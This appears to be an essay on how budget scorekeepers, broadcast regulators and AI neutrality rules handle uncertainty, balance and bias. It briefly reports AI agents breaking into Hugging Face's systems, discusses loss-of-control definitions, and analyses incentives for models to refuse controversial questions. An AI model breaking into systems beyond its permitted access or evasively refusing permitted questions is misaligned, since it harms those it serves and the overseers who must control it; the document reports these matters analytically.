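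Manski proposes that the office publish a low score and a high score for each bill, both based on plausible assumptions. If the rules require a single figure, the office could pick one between them. British departments already give upper and lower bounds when they assess proposed laws. American officials have been less keen, and Manski repeats a possibly apocryphal story in which President Lyndon Johnson told an economist to give him a single number instead of a range.

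*Communicating Uncertainty in Budgetary and Economic Estimates* (Elmendorf, 2014) gives practical reasons for the Congressional Budget Office to publish single figures rather than ranges. Congress adds up the cost of the bills it passes and compares the total with legal limits. If a bill may cost at most $1.5 trillion and its estimated cost ranges from $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, nobody can say whether it complies. Most of the office's models also don't produce ranges easily, and people tend to quote whichever end they like. The office is more willing to give a range when no budget rule needs a single figure. In 2014 it estimated that a minimum wage of $10.10 would eliminate 500,000 jobs, with a likely range from almost none to a million.

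Elmendorf is right about the budget rules, but Manski's proposal already allows for them. Selective quotation is a real problem, but a single score doesn't prevent it, because opponents of the health law could quote Holtz-Eakin's figure instead. Manski also warned, in remarks that the National Academies summarise, that the custom of taking scores at face value could eventually break down. An AI adviser has less excuse than the budget office for hiding its uncertainty, because no budget rule requires a minister to choose a benefits system based on one number.

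### Costing manifestos in the Netherlands

The CPB, the planning bureau the Dutch government founded in 1945, has costed whole party manifestos before elections since 1986. Parties volunteer their plans, and the CPB uses the same baseline and models to estimate what each would do to the budget, employment and household incomes. It doesn't say which manifesto is best.

This lets voters attribute differences between the results to the plans, which they couldn't do if each party made its own estimates using its own assumptions about the economy. It also gives parties a reason to design policies that do well in the CPB's models. Parties see preliminary results and can revise their plans before publication, which helps them fix honest mistakes but also makes it easier to design for the models. If the models leave out a benefit, such as the long-run return on better schools, every manifesto gets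 too little credit for it. The CPB can't make parties take part, and Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom won the 2023 election without submitting its plans.

A ministry could borrow the Dutch method by having one adviser assess every supplier's automation plan against the same baseline. The suppliers would soon learn what the adviser measured, so the ministry would need to change some of the tests and keep them secret.

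### Two panels on AI

Scientific panels summarise evidence on much broader questions than the cost of a bill. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commented on a draft, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

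They record disagreement by describing the competing views and then the evidence. On jobs, they write that some economists expect new work to replace what AI eliminates, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. They report that early studies show no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for junior workers in occupations such as writing. This is a fair way to present an open question, though the summary doesn't say how many economists hold each view. The summary also calls a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration by 2030 all plausible, without saying how likely each is. A government deciding whether to race would want to know whether the chance of acceleration is 5% or 50%. The new edition does add forecasts and scenarios from outside organisations to make the possibilities more specific.

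The choice of subject has a similar effect to the choice of budget window. The 2026 edition concentrates on new risks from the most capable systems, and drops bias, privacy and environmental harm, which the first edition covered. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that AI also has large benefits but do not focus on them. A minister whose only briefing on automation was this report would get a thorough account of the possible harms but little about the possible benefits.

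The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It defines a balanced analysis as one "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism", which is closer to due weight than to equal treatment. The members affirm broad agreement with the findings but don't have to endorse every point. This prevents any one member from vetoing a conclusion, but readers can't tell who disagreed with what.

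The panel published its first thematic brief in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. An AI adviser could usefully do the same, because people on each side of the racing debate tend to treat missing evidence as support for their own view.

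In February Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss-of-control scenarios. The difference in tone partly reflects the new incident, but the two also define loss of control differently. In the February report, the term means that systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The UN panel uses it whenever people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, which is a much easier condition to meet. An adviser who quoted both without the definitions would make the change look larger than it was.

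The two bodies also overlap. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least two other panel members were senior advisers to the report. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent bodies would be. It is hard, too, to describe a danger without recommending anything. In the September announcement, panel member Qinghua Lu says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which is a recommendation the budget office would not publish.

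The panel's latest brief, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which the UN Innovation Network posted on 20 November, finds that developing frontier models is only one route to benefiting from AI. Systems built for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. A smaller country that asks whether to join the race should hear about that option, and the panel can point it out without telling any country to take it.

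### A score for the benefits system

The minister's plan to automate disability benefits would suit a score quite well. In the ministry's trial the system got 7% of claims wrong and the assessors 10%, although the system did worse on claims involving mental illness. Suppose the ministry handles 200,000 claims a year in the same mix as the trial. A scorekeeper might expect the system to do one percentage point worse on new claims than on old ones, since people will change how they fill in the forms. With these invented figures, the score for one year could look like this:

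| Part of the score | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Assessors decide every claim and get 20,000 wrong |
| Central estimate | The system gets 16,000 wrong, which is 4,000 fewer |
| Range | 250 to 7,750 fewer wrong decisions |
| Low end assumes | The system does two points worse than in the trial, and mental illness claims rise from 20% to 30% of the total |
| High end assumes | The system does as well as in the trial, and mental illness claims fall to 10% |
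| Effects left out | Claimants' interest in a human decision-maker, the assessors' loss of skill, and the ministry's dependence on one supplier |
| What would change the estimate | A trial on new claims, or a different mix of claims; above about 43% mental illness claims, the system would make more mistakes than the assessors |

Stating the assumption behind each end of the range partly addresses Elmendorf's worry about selective quotation. If a supporter quotes 7,750, readers can ask why they expect mental illness claims to fall by half.

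The baseline needs as much scrutiny here as it did in the Senate. If the ministry has already paid for training that should cut the assessors' error rate to 8%, the assessors would also get 16,000 claims wrong, and the central benefit of automation would be zero. The supplier would prefer a baseline without the training, and the assessors' union would prefer one with it. The score should show the results for both baselines and indicate which baseline reflects the ministry's existing commitments.

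A three-year window could also mislead, because it would include the ministry's savings on salaries but miss a later price rise. In the sixth year, the supplier might charge more, knowing that the ministry no longer had enough assessors to take the work back. A scorekeeper may be unable to estimate the increase, but can at least state that including it would make automation look worse.

Rivlin's rule allows a scorekeeper to describe other options. If assessors kept the mental illness claims and the system took the rest, the central estimate would be 6,000 fewer mistakes instead of 4,000. The minister could see the advantage without a recommendation. However, choosing which alternatives to include gives the scorekeeper some of the influence that the ban on recommendations was supposed to remove, so the minister's critics should be able to request a score for their own alternative.

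Rules like the budget office's would bar the AI adviser from choosing the baseline or the assumptions because of its conflict of interest, but would still let it collect data and check calculations.

### What resists scoring in a race

Analysts can score parts of the racing question in the same way. They can estimate what a new data centre would cost, or how much output a country would lose if it adopted AI more slowly. In its annual outlook, CBO (2026) already expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth.

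A rival's behaviour is much harder to score because no equivalent of current law can serve as a baseline. The budget office can assume that American policy stays the same, since Congress is asking what would happen if it changed that policy. If analysts assumed that China's policy would stay the same whatever the US did, they would leave out most of the question. The tariff error shows how badly such an assumption can mislead even within one government.

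Historical records don't help much in estimating the chance of losing control of an AI system either. The analysts who scored the railway bill could count past spills. One incident at Hugging Face shows that some failures are possible, but it is very little evidence of how often a far more capable system would cause a disaster.

A middle estimate would also be the wrong summary of the risks of racing. It suits the budget office because the office scores hundreds of bills, so some of its overestimates and underestimates cancel out, and Congress can correct a mistake the next year. But if racing had a 6% chance of ending in catastrophe, the middle outcome would include no catastrophe. The adviser would have to report that small chance separately and let the principal weigh it against a rival's lead.

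Manski's own research suggests a better format for these parts. With Daniel Nagin, he studied whether young offenders in Utah were more likely to reoffend after confinement or after treatment in the community. If judges had been choosing whichever sentence best prevented reoffending, the data suggested that confining everyone would increase it. If judges had been confining only the higher-risk offenders, the data suggested that confining everyone would reduce it. Manski and Nagin published both results with the assumption behind each. An adviser on racing could likewise give one estimate that assumes the rival would slow down in response and another that assumes it wouldn't. If the estimates favored different choices, the principal would know to investigate the rival's intentions first.

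## Balance and due weight: what broadcasting rules require

Unlike budget scorekeepers, broadcasters air the arguments about a bill, so their regulators have had to decide how much of each side an audience should hear. American regulators required stations to air contrasting views for almost four decades, then dropped the rule. British regulators still enforce a balance rule, though it doesn't require equal time.

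### The Fairness Doctrine

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, set out the Fairness Doctrine in 1949. Hazlett (1989), in *The Fairness Doctrine and the First Amendment*, quotes its two duties. Stations had to cover "vitally important controversial issues of interest to the community" and give "a reasonable opportunity for the presentation of contrasting viewpoints". A station could air the other side in a different programme and choose who would speak for it, and it didn't have to give each side equal time.

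The doctrine reached the Supreme Court because of a single broadcast. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* recounts that the Reverend Billy James Hargis made allegations about a journalist on a right-wing station in Pennsylvania, and the journalist demanded free time to respond. The FCC sided with the journalist and ordered the station to provide it. The station argued that the order violated its freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1969.

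The Court began its argument with the scarcity of frequencies. Far more people wanted to broadcast than the airwaves could carry, because stations on the same frequency would interfere with each other. The government had to turn most applicants away, and the Court held that it could therefore require the few it licensed to carry views other than their own. Broadcasters warned that stations would drop controversial subjects altogether. According to the official text in U.S. Reports, the Court called this danger "at best speculative" and expected the FCC to guard against it. The justices left room to reconsider if experience proved the broadcasters right.

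The FCC opened an inquiry into whether the fairness doctrine was still constitutional under current market conditions, and whether it had a "chilling effect" that frightened stations away from controversy. By 1985 it had concluded that the doctrine did discourage coverage, and it stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987. Much of the evidence came from broadcasters, who wanted the rule gone, but the mechanism they described is believable. A station that aired one side of a dispute might have to give away airtime, pay lawyers to answer complaints and defend its licence, and it could avoid this by playing music instead. The duty to cover controversial issues should have prevented that, but the FCC found a station in breach of it only once, in 1976, when a West Virginia station had neglected strip mining.

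An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how both parties abused the fairness doctrine. Under President Kennedy, Democrats organised fairness complaints against right-wing radio stations, hoping the stations would find it too expensive to keep responding.

### Radio after the repeal

If the Fairness Doctrine had been scaring stations away from public affairs, its repeal should have brought more news and talk. Hazlett and Sosa (1997) tested this in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, using data on radio formats before and after deregulation. In a version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they report that informational programming "increased dramatically immediately after controls were ended". The FCC had begun to relax its control of radio content in 1981, before it dropped the doctrine.

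This is good evidence against the claim that the doctrine increased the amount of information on the radio, but weaker evidence that the doctrine suppressed it, because other things changed at the same time. Music listeners were moving from AM to FM, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Satellites made it cheap to distribute a national talk show, and Rush Limbaugh's began in 1988. No similar group of American stations stayed under the doctrine, so nobody can say how much AM radio would have changed anyway.

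A station's format also doesn't show the range of opinions it airs, since a station that broadcast one man's views all day would count as informational. Critics of the repeal blame it for the conservative slant of talk radio, but the historian Paul Matzko, quoted in Econlib (2021), traces the slant to the government's creation of a national public broadcaster in the 1970s. In his account, public radio had already drawn away liberal listeners, so commercial stations could attract a larger audience with right-wing hosts. Hazlett and Sosa's data can't settle that dispute. The chilling effect was probably real, but its size is unknown. The repeal may have produced more political speech without exposing any particular listener to more disagreement.

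### Due impartiality in Britain

British broadcasters must follow a code written by Ofcom, the communications regulator. *Section five* of the code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". It states that broadcasters need not give every view equal time or include every argument. The *Broadcasting Act 1990* had already specified that due impartiality does not mean "absolute neutrality on every issue or detachment from fundamental democratic principles".

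Special rules apply to matters of political controversy, which Ofcom defines as issues on which "politicians, industry and/or the media are in debate". This is the behavioural test again, so a manufactured dispute can trigger the rules. It does less damage than under an equal-time rule, because it still gets only due weight. On major matters, a national channel must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views", either in the same programme or in "clearly linked and timely programmes".

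Under due impartiality rules, presenters other than newsreaders may give their own opinions if the audience also hears alternatives, but the company that owns the channel may not give its own.

Ofcom justifies these rules by broadcasting's influence, not by scarcity. In its decision to fine the channel GB News, it argues that this influence is unusually powerful, and that the rules keep broadcasting from being "hijacked by wealthy or well-placed interests". The case concerned an hour-long programme in February 2024 in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, answered questions from a studio audience. GB News said an independent polling company had chosen undecided voters, nobody had seen their questions in advance, and many of the questions were hostile. It also said it had expected the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, to appear in a second programme within weeks.

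Ofcom fined GB News £100,000 after finding that neither the programme nor any linked one had given the audience a wide enough range of views. The High Court upheld the finding on 4 December 2026. The court also refused permission to challenge the penalty (Crane, 2026, *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth*). GB News blamed Ofcom, saying that Labour had put its participation on hold when the investigation began. The judge replied that the channel should have made other arrangements: "There was no plan B" (RadioToday, 2026, *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine*). GB News is considering an appeal.

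Neither hard questions nor a brief mention of an opposing case can substitute for presenting that case. In January 2025 Kevin O'Sullivan, a presenter on Talk, told his audience that the government had cancelled local elections because it feared losing them. According to Tobitt's *Being a 'shock jock' doesn't excuse you from impartiality rules*, the station's owner defended him as a well-known "shock jock" whose listeners expected partisan opinions. Ofcom found a breach because O'Sullivan and his guests "dismissed or denigrated" the government's explanation whenever it came up.

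Critics fault Ofcom for regulating both too much and too little. In *British Ofcom Investigates Airing of Trump Interview Calling Climate Change a "Hoax"*, the American law professor Turley (2026) describes it as part of a British "censorship system". In *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, Barnett (2026) thinks Ofcom lets GB News get away with being a right-wing channel. Ofcom allows politicians to present current affairs but generally not news, and Barnett points to a study of one week of GB News's evening programmes, in which 39 of the 42 subjects were news events of that day.

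Barnett also goes too far in denying that free speech and impartiality conflict. The European case law he relies on lets governments interfere with free expression when it is "necessary in a democratic society", so courts treat impartiality rules as an interference and decide whether it is justified.

The rules are also slow to take effect. Ofcom announced its finding against GB News two days before Sunak called the 2024 election, but the court case kept the penalty on hold for more than two years. In November 2025 GB News broadcast an interview in which President Trump called climate change a hoax without being challenged. In a letter about the *Work of Ofcom evidence session* (2026), the chair of a House of Commons committee complained that Ofcom had taken more than four months to open an investigation after a complaint about the repeat broadcast. Ofcom aims to assess complaints within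 15 working days.

### False balance at the BBC

The BBC Trust (2011), which then governed the BBC, published a review of the corporation's science coverage. Steve Jones, an emeritus professor of genetics at University College London, wrote the main assessment, and researchers at Imperial College London analysed the content of programmes from two periods in 2009 and 2010.

Jones admired most of what he found. His main complaint, Chemistry World reports, was that "over-rigid" use of the impartiality guidelines sometimes gave "undue attention to marginal opinion". His leading example was climate change. Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC’s coverage* reports that he called the coverage a "microcosm of false balance" because it gave the impression of two equally valid positions on whether climate change was happening, despite overwhelming evidence that it was. He wanted the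 BBC to give views due weight instead.

The Trust agreed, and the BBC announced a science editor and a forum for programme-makers to share information. Daily habits took longer to change. In March 2014, Jones said that BBC News was still making the same mistakes (Ponsford 2014, *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*). That July the Trust called the problem "a matter of training and ongoing shared editorial judgement" (reproduced on the blog North Coast Voices, 2014) and noted that seminars for staff were continuing. In 2018 Fran Unsworth, the BBC's director of news, told staff in a briefing that they didn't need to include outright deniers of climate change, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny the result of Saturday's football match.

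The BBC's 2011 guidelines already had the right principle, asking for due impartiality rather than equal time. But a producer with an hour to fill a slot could still find it safer to book one guest from each side than to judge the evidence and defend that judgement later. An AI developer that fears complaints has the same incentive, since few people will complain if it trains a model to write "experts disagree" about everything.

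### Economists and the Brexit referendum

In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the BBC applied a stricter kind of balance. Its referendum guidelines, quoted in MeCCSA's *The BBC, the Referendum and "Post-truth Politics"*, rejected measuring balance with a "stopwatch" but called for "a proper balance between the two sides", regardless of how much support each had. Mark Damazer, a former BBC executive, writes in *Prospect* that before the campaign the BBC's coverage had largely followed opinion in parliament, where few members wanted to leave. During the campaign, Leave campaigners, who had been one voice among several, became half of the debate.

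The economist Simon Wren-Lewis argues on his blog Mainly Macro (2017) that the BBC's coverage of the Brexit referendum misled voters about economics. Economists almost unanimously expected Brexit to make Britain poorer in the long term, but the BBC presented their view as one side's opinion and paired it with an opposing one. Wren-Lewis considers the forecast as close to certain as man-made climate change, and thinks Remain lost the referendum because the BBC did not treat it that way.

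James Harding, then the BBC's director of news, defended its Brexit referendum coverage in the Observer. He said due impartiality and "broad balance" left journalists "free to make judgments on the validity of stories" and to challenge facts and figures (quoted in *BBC let public down with referendum coverage*, from the pro-Remain site InFacts). The media scholar Beckett (2016), usually a critic of the BBC, also defended it in *Was the BBC biased over Brexit?* against Remain supporters who seemed to want it to call the Leave campaign a pack of lies. InFacts accepted that both campaigns deserved equal airtime, but thought the BBC should have questioned its guests harder and spent less time on spokespeople from the official campaigns.

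Wren-Lewis is right about weight but overstates the certainty. Human influence on the climate is a finding about something already happening, whereas the economists were making a forecast. The direction of the long-term effect of leaving had strong support, because trade barriers tend to reduce trade, but its size was much less certain. The Treasury also forecast a recession immediately after a vote to leave, and none came. Good coverage would have treated these as separate claims with different amounts of evidence. The claim that the BBC's choices decided the result is even harder to defend, since nobody can rerun the campaign with different coverage.

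The referendum also depended partly on questions of value, such as who should make Britain's laws, and equal treatment suited those questions. But the BBC's guideline applied to the whole contest, which made it easy for producers to treat the two sides equally on questions of fact too.

Even a correct rebuttal can leave the wrong impression. The Independent reports that the BBC later publicised a claim that a hard Brexit could make the economy £135 billion larger. The Today programme interviewed the report's author, Patrick Minford, and another economist who disagreed with him. A listener who heard one economist on each side could easily have concluded that the profession was evenly split. A sentence about how many economists agreed with Minford would have helped, and an AI adviser always has room to include one.

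### Applying broadcasting rules to an AI adviser

Parts of the British code transfer easily to the invented minister who asks an AI adviser whether to automate disability benefits.

| Rule for broadcasters | Counterpart for the AI adviser |
|---|---|
| Owners keep their political opinions off air | The developer's opinion on automation stays out of the answer |
| Presenters disclose personal interests that could call impartiality into question | The adviser discloses that its developer sells the benefits system |
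| Presenters may give their own views if the audience also hears alternatives | The adviser may recommend automation if it also explains the case against |
| Significant views get due weight, without misrepresentation | The adviser reports the 15% error rate on mental illness claims along with the 7% overall |

If the ban on owners' opinions is extended to AI developers, it needs to drop one exemption. Ofcom exempts opinions about the provision of programme services, so a channel can campaign on broadcasting policy. The equivalent exemption for AI developers would cover AI policy, where their commercial interest is greatest.

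The legal justification is harder to transfer. The kind of scarcity at issue in *Red Lion* doesn't apply, because nobody needs a frequency to offer an AI model and one model doesn't interfere with another. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, but American courts have already heard a similar argument about newspapers. Florida once required any newspaper that attacked a political candidate to print the candidate's reply, and the law's defenders argued that few people could afford to start a competing paper. The Supreme Court struck the law down anyway in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). It objected to the government telling editors what to print and feared that editors would avoid controversy, a danger it had dismissed as speculative for radio five years earlier. *Substantive Media Regulation* (Magarian, 2008) cites the case in an account of how such regulation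 fell out of favour.

Ofcom's argument from influence fits AI better, since a few models advise enormous numbers of people. In the United States it would still face the free-speech objection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. That case concerned social media platforms, and it is less clear that a model's answers count as anyone's speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

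The objection goes beyond American law. *Making the Fairness Doctrine Great Again* (Hazlett, 2018) opposed conservatives who wanted to use government pressure against Google, Facebook and Twitter, and argued that biased regulation does more harm than biased media. A government racing a rival could use a balance rule against a model that recommends restraint, much as Kennedy's allies used the Fairness Doctrine. Narrow duties are safer because officials can abuse a requirement that the adviser be fair to both sides far more easily than a requirement that it disclose who sells the benefits system. A government that sets terms only for the models it buys, as the United States now does, also interferes less than one that regulates every model.

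Broadcasters can spread balance over several programmes because a regulator can look at the schedule and the audience can watch the next episode. A conversation with an AI model has no schedule, and the minister may ask once and act on the answer. That answer therefore has to include the case against automation, and planning to provide it later would be even less useful than GB News's plan for Starmer. Complaints would be a poor way to enforce such a rule. *A fine old mess* (Stanley, 2026) reports that more than 500 people complained about the Sunak programme, but only the minister sees the AI model's answer, and someone who has never heard the other side may not notice that it's missing.

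Ofcom can judge only what a channel broadcast, but an auditor who can rerun the minister's question a thousand times can count how often the answer leaves out the mental illness figures. That count wouldn't show whether this minister got a bad answer.

Avoidance is likely to be a bigger problem for AI than it was for radio. Airing the other side took up minutes a station could have sold, but adding a paragraph costs a developer almost nothing. The developer therefore has much more reason to avoid a topic because of the risk of a penalty than because of the expense of balance. A news channel can't drop politics without losing its audience, but a model that declined to discuss whether to automate benefits would still be useful for drafting letters and writing code. A rule that punished slanted answers and ignored refusals would encourage developers to make their models refuse.

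For this reason, the FCC's neglected duty to cover controversial issues is worth copying. An auditor could enforce it by asking an AI adviser the questions that ministers ask and recording how often it declines to answer. Vague answers would be harder to count, because a page on the importance of consulting stakeholders is technically a response. The auditor would therefore also need to check whether the answer contained the trial's error rates and the main objections to automation.

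## Neutrality rules for AI models and how compliance is tested

The United States demands neutrality only of the AI models that federal agencies buy, and has no equivalent of the Fairness Doctrine for AI models in general. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. That December, the president's budget director, Vought (2025), turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04). The memorandum covers every large language model an agency procures, which includes the models behind all the main chatbots.

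The order has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

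Truth-seeking is close to due weight. It also requires a little calibration, since a model must admit uncertainty but needn't give a probability. Ideological neutrality is a narrow kind of independence that keeps the developer's politics out of the answer but not its commercial interests. Suppose the company that sells the disability benefits system trained its adviser to emphasize the advantages of automation. Giving a false error rate would breach truth-seeking, but using true figures in a sales pitch might breach neither principle, because wanting to sell software is not a partisan or ideological judgment.

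The second principle also concerns intent, so a developer that didn't mean to build in a slant complies even if its model has one.

### What the contracts require

Since 11 December 2025, agencies have had to include terms on both principles in every new request for a language model. They should also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, and do so before extending them at the latest. Vendors have to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way, such as an ordinary inbox, for users to complain about answers that violate the principles.

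An agency that wants more assurance can ask about the standing instructions the model receives, the results of any bias tests, and changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Agencies should make compliance a condition of payment, so they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation.

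By 11 March 2026, each agency also had to set up a process for its staff to report violations. Staff can report an openly partisan answer more easily than one that leaves out a fact. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

National security systems are exempt, although the memorandum encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. This exemption leaves a large gap in the coverage of advice on racing. American intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet missile force in 1958, and that kind of work is now done on exempt systems. The rule might not cover an AI model that helps an intelligence analyst estimate how many chips China has, even though it covers one that helps the same government answer routine letters.

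Each agency writes its own contract terms, and the wording can change the standard. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* gave contracting officers a clause requiring that a system not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The clause drops the word "intentionally", so a vendor could be in breach for an unintended slant. "Viewpoint" is much broader than "partisan". For example, the claim that the benefits system is too inaccurate to use is a viewpoint, and a model that reported strong evidence against that claim would be disfavouring it. The clause also requires factual, grounded answers, which should protect such a model, but it doesn't specify which duty takes priority.

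The clause has stronger enforcement provisions than the memorandum. Contractors must test for bias, recheck their systems every year and warn the department before making material changes. If a contractor breaches the clause, the department sets a deadline for correcting the problem. After that deadline, it can withhold payment, switch off functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract. Contractors must also acknowledge that the AI's output is only advisory for decisions with legal or significant effects. For now, the department has excluded its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. The same letter directs officials to give priority to American-developed AI, which is a legitimate purchasing policy but shows that the department favours one side in the AI race while requiring neutrality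 from its contractors' systems.

### Changes during 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, spent the summer drafting a clause for wider use. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports, describes the objections of the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM. The alliance argued that the draft's standards were vague and that a model that produces its answers by probability can't be perfectly accurate. It wanted the clause to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" from vendors. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections to a revised draft, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

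GSA issued the clause anyway around the end of September, as a deviation from the ordinary purchasing regulations. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) found that some people who commented on the drafts were relieved to have the clause but still worried about how it would work. The Pentagon followed on 23 October with a memo to its acquisition leaders, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The exemption covers systems rather than departments, so the Pentagon has to apply the principles to its office software even if its war-planning tools are exempt.

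The clauses are too new to have much of an enforcement record. The heaviest pressure on a developer has come from a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude, not over slanted answers. 商傳媒 reports that Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and at one point ordered agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld a designation in September. Other developers could still conclude that pleasing the administration matters more than any test score. That is an unhealthy incentive for a company whose model may have to advise the same administration that its race with China is a mistake.

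### What developers promise

Developers' own standards reach further than the federal rule because they also cover conversations with ordinary users. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. Claude therefore has to apply something like Dearden's epistemic test in each conversation to decide what is contested.

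The constitution also treats deliberate vagueness as a failure of honesty, so Claude may decline to give an opinion but shouldn't be vague to avoid controversy. Claude should assess Anthropic's products and policy positions as candidly as anyone else's. Anthropic wants Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's behaviour could do to the company, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight in its advice. These provisions come closer than anything in the federal rule to covering an adviser whose developer sells the benefits system.

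The 2025 text of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, instructs models to take an objective point of view by default, describe the significant positions fairly, and give each one attention that matches its support, which is essentially due weight. A separate rule forbids models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints or refusing to discuss controversial topics.

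| Text | Senses of neutrality it uses | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order and memorandum | Due weight; independence from the developer's politics | The developer's commercial interests |
| Energy Department clause | The same, plus something near equal treatment of viewpoints | What to do when the evidence favours one viewpoint |
| Anthropic's constitution | Reticence and balance on contested questions; calibration; independence | Who checks Claude's judgement of what is contested |
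| OpenAI's Model Spec | Due weight; independence | Whose support for a position counts, experts' or the public's |

None of the four makes equal approval the standard, although Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) comes close by stating the company's hope that people across the political spectrum will see Claude as fair. According to a footnote in the same post, customers who build their own products on Claude don't have to follow Anthropic's standards of even-handedness and can configure the model to reflect their own values. A ministry that hires a contractor to build its adviser may get the contractor's configuration, so it has to test the finished product.

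### The paired-prompts test

Federal buyers can ask vendors for results from paired prompts, a method that both the memorandum and the Energy Department's clause mention by name. Anthropic published an automated version in November 2025.

1. The testers choose a disputed topic and write two matching requests from opposing sides. One might ask for the case for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for the Republicans'.
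2. The model answers each request in a separate conversation, so it doesn't know about the other one.
3. A second AI model compares the two answers. If one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got bullet points, the pair scores badly on even-handedness.
4. The grader also records whether each answer acknowledges the opposing view, and whether the model refused.
5. The testers average the results over all the pairs.

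Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned the opposing view in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Opus refused 5% of requests and Sonnet 3%, while Llama 4 refused 9%. The table lists the main even-handedness scores beside newer ones from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

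| Developer | November 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 66% | – |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 82% |

Grok's score fell sharply, but the columns aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic ran Grok 4 with xAI's standing instructions and GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and such instructions can change a score appreciably. Phan and colleagues also describe the measure differently, giving a model credit for declining both requests when neither is acceptable. Newer models have replaced most of those in the table. Anthropic still includes a political bias test in its releases, and in May 2026 it reported that Opus 4.8 was much more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives.

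A model's score can also change after its developer releases it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) ran the public test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Meta's released version scored 82%, but the score fell to about 50% after they trained the model further on slanted answers, some progressive and some conservative. Anyone who adapts a model for a ministry could accidentally cause a similar drop, so the vendor's original score does not guarantee that the adapted model is neutral.

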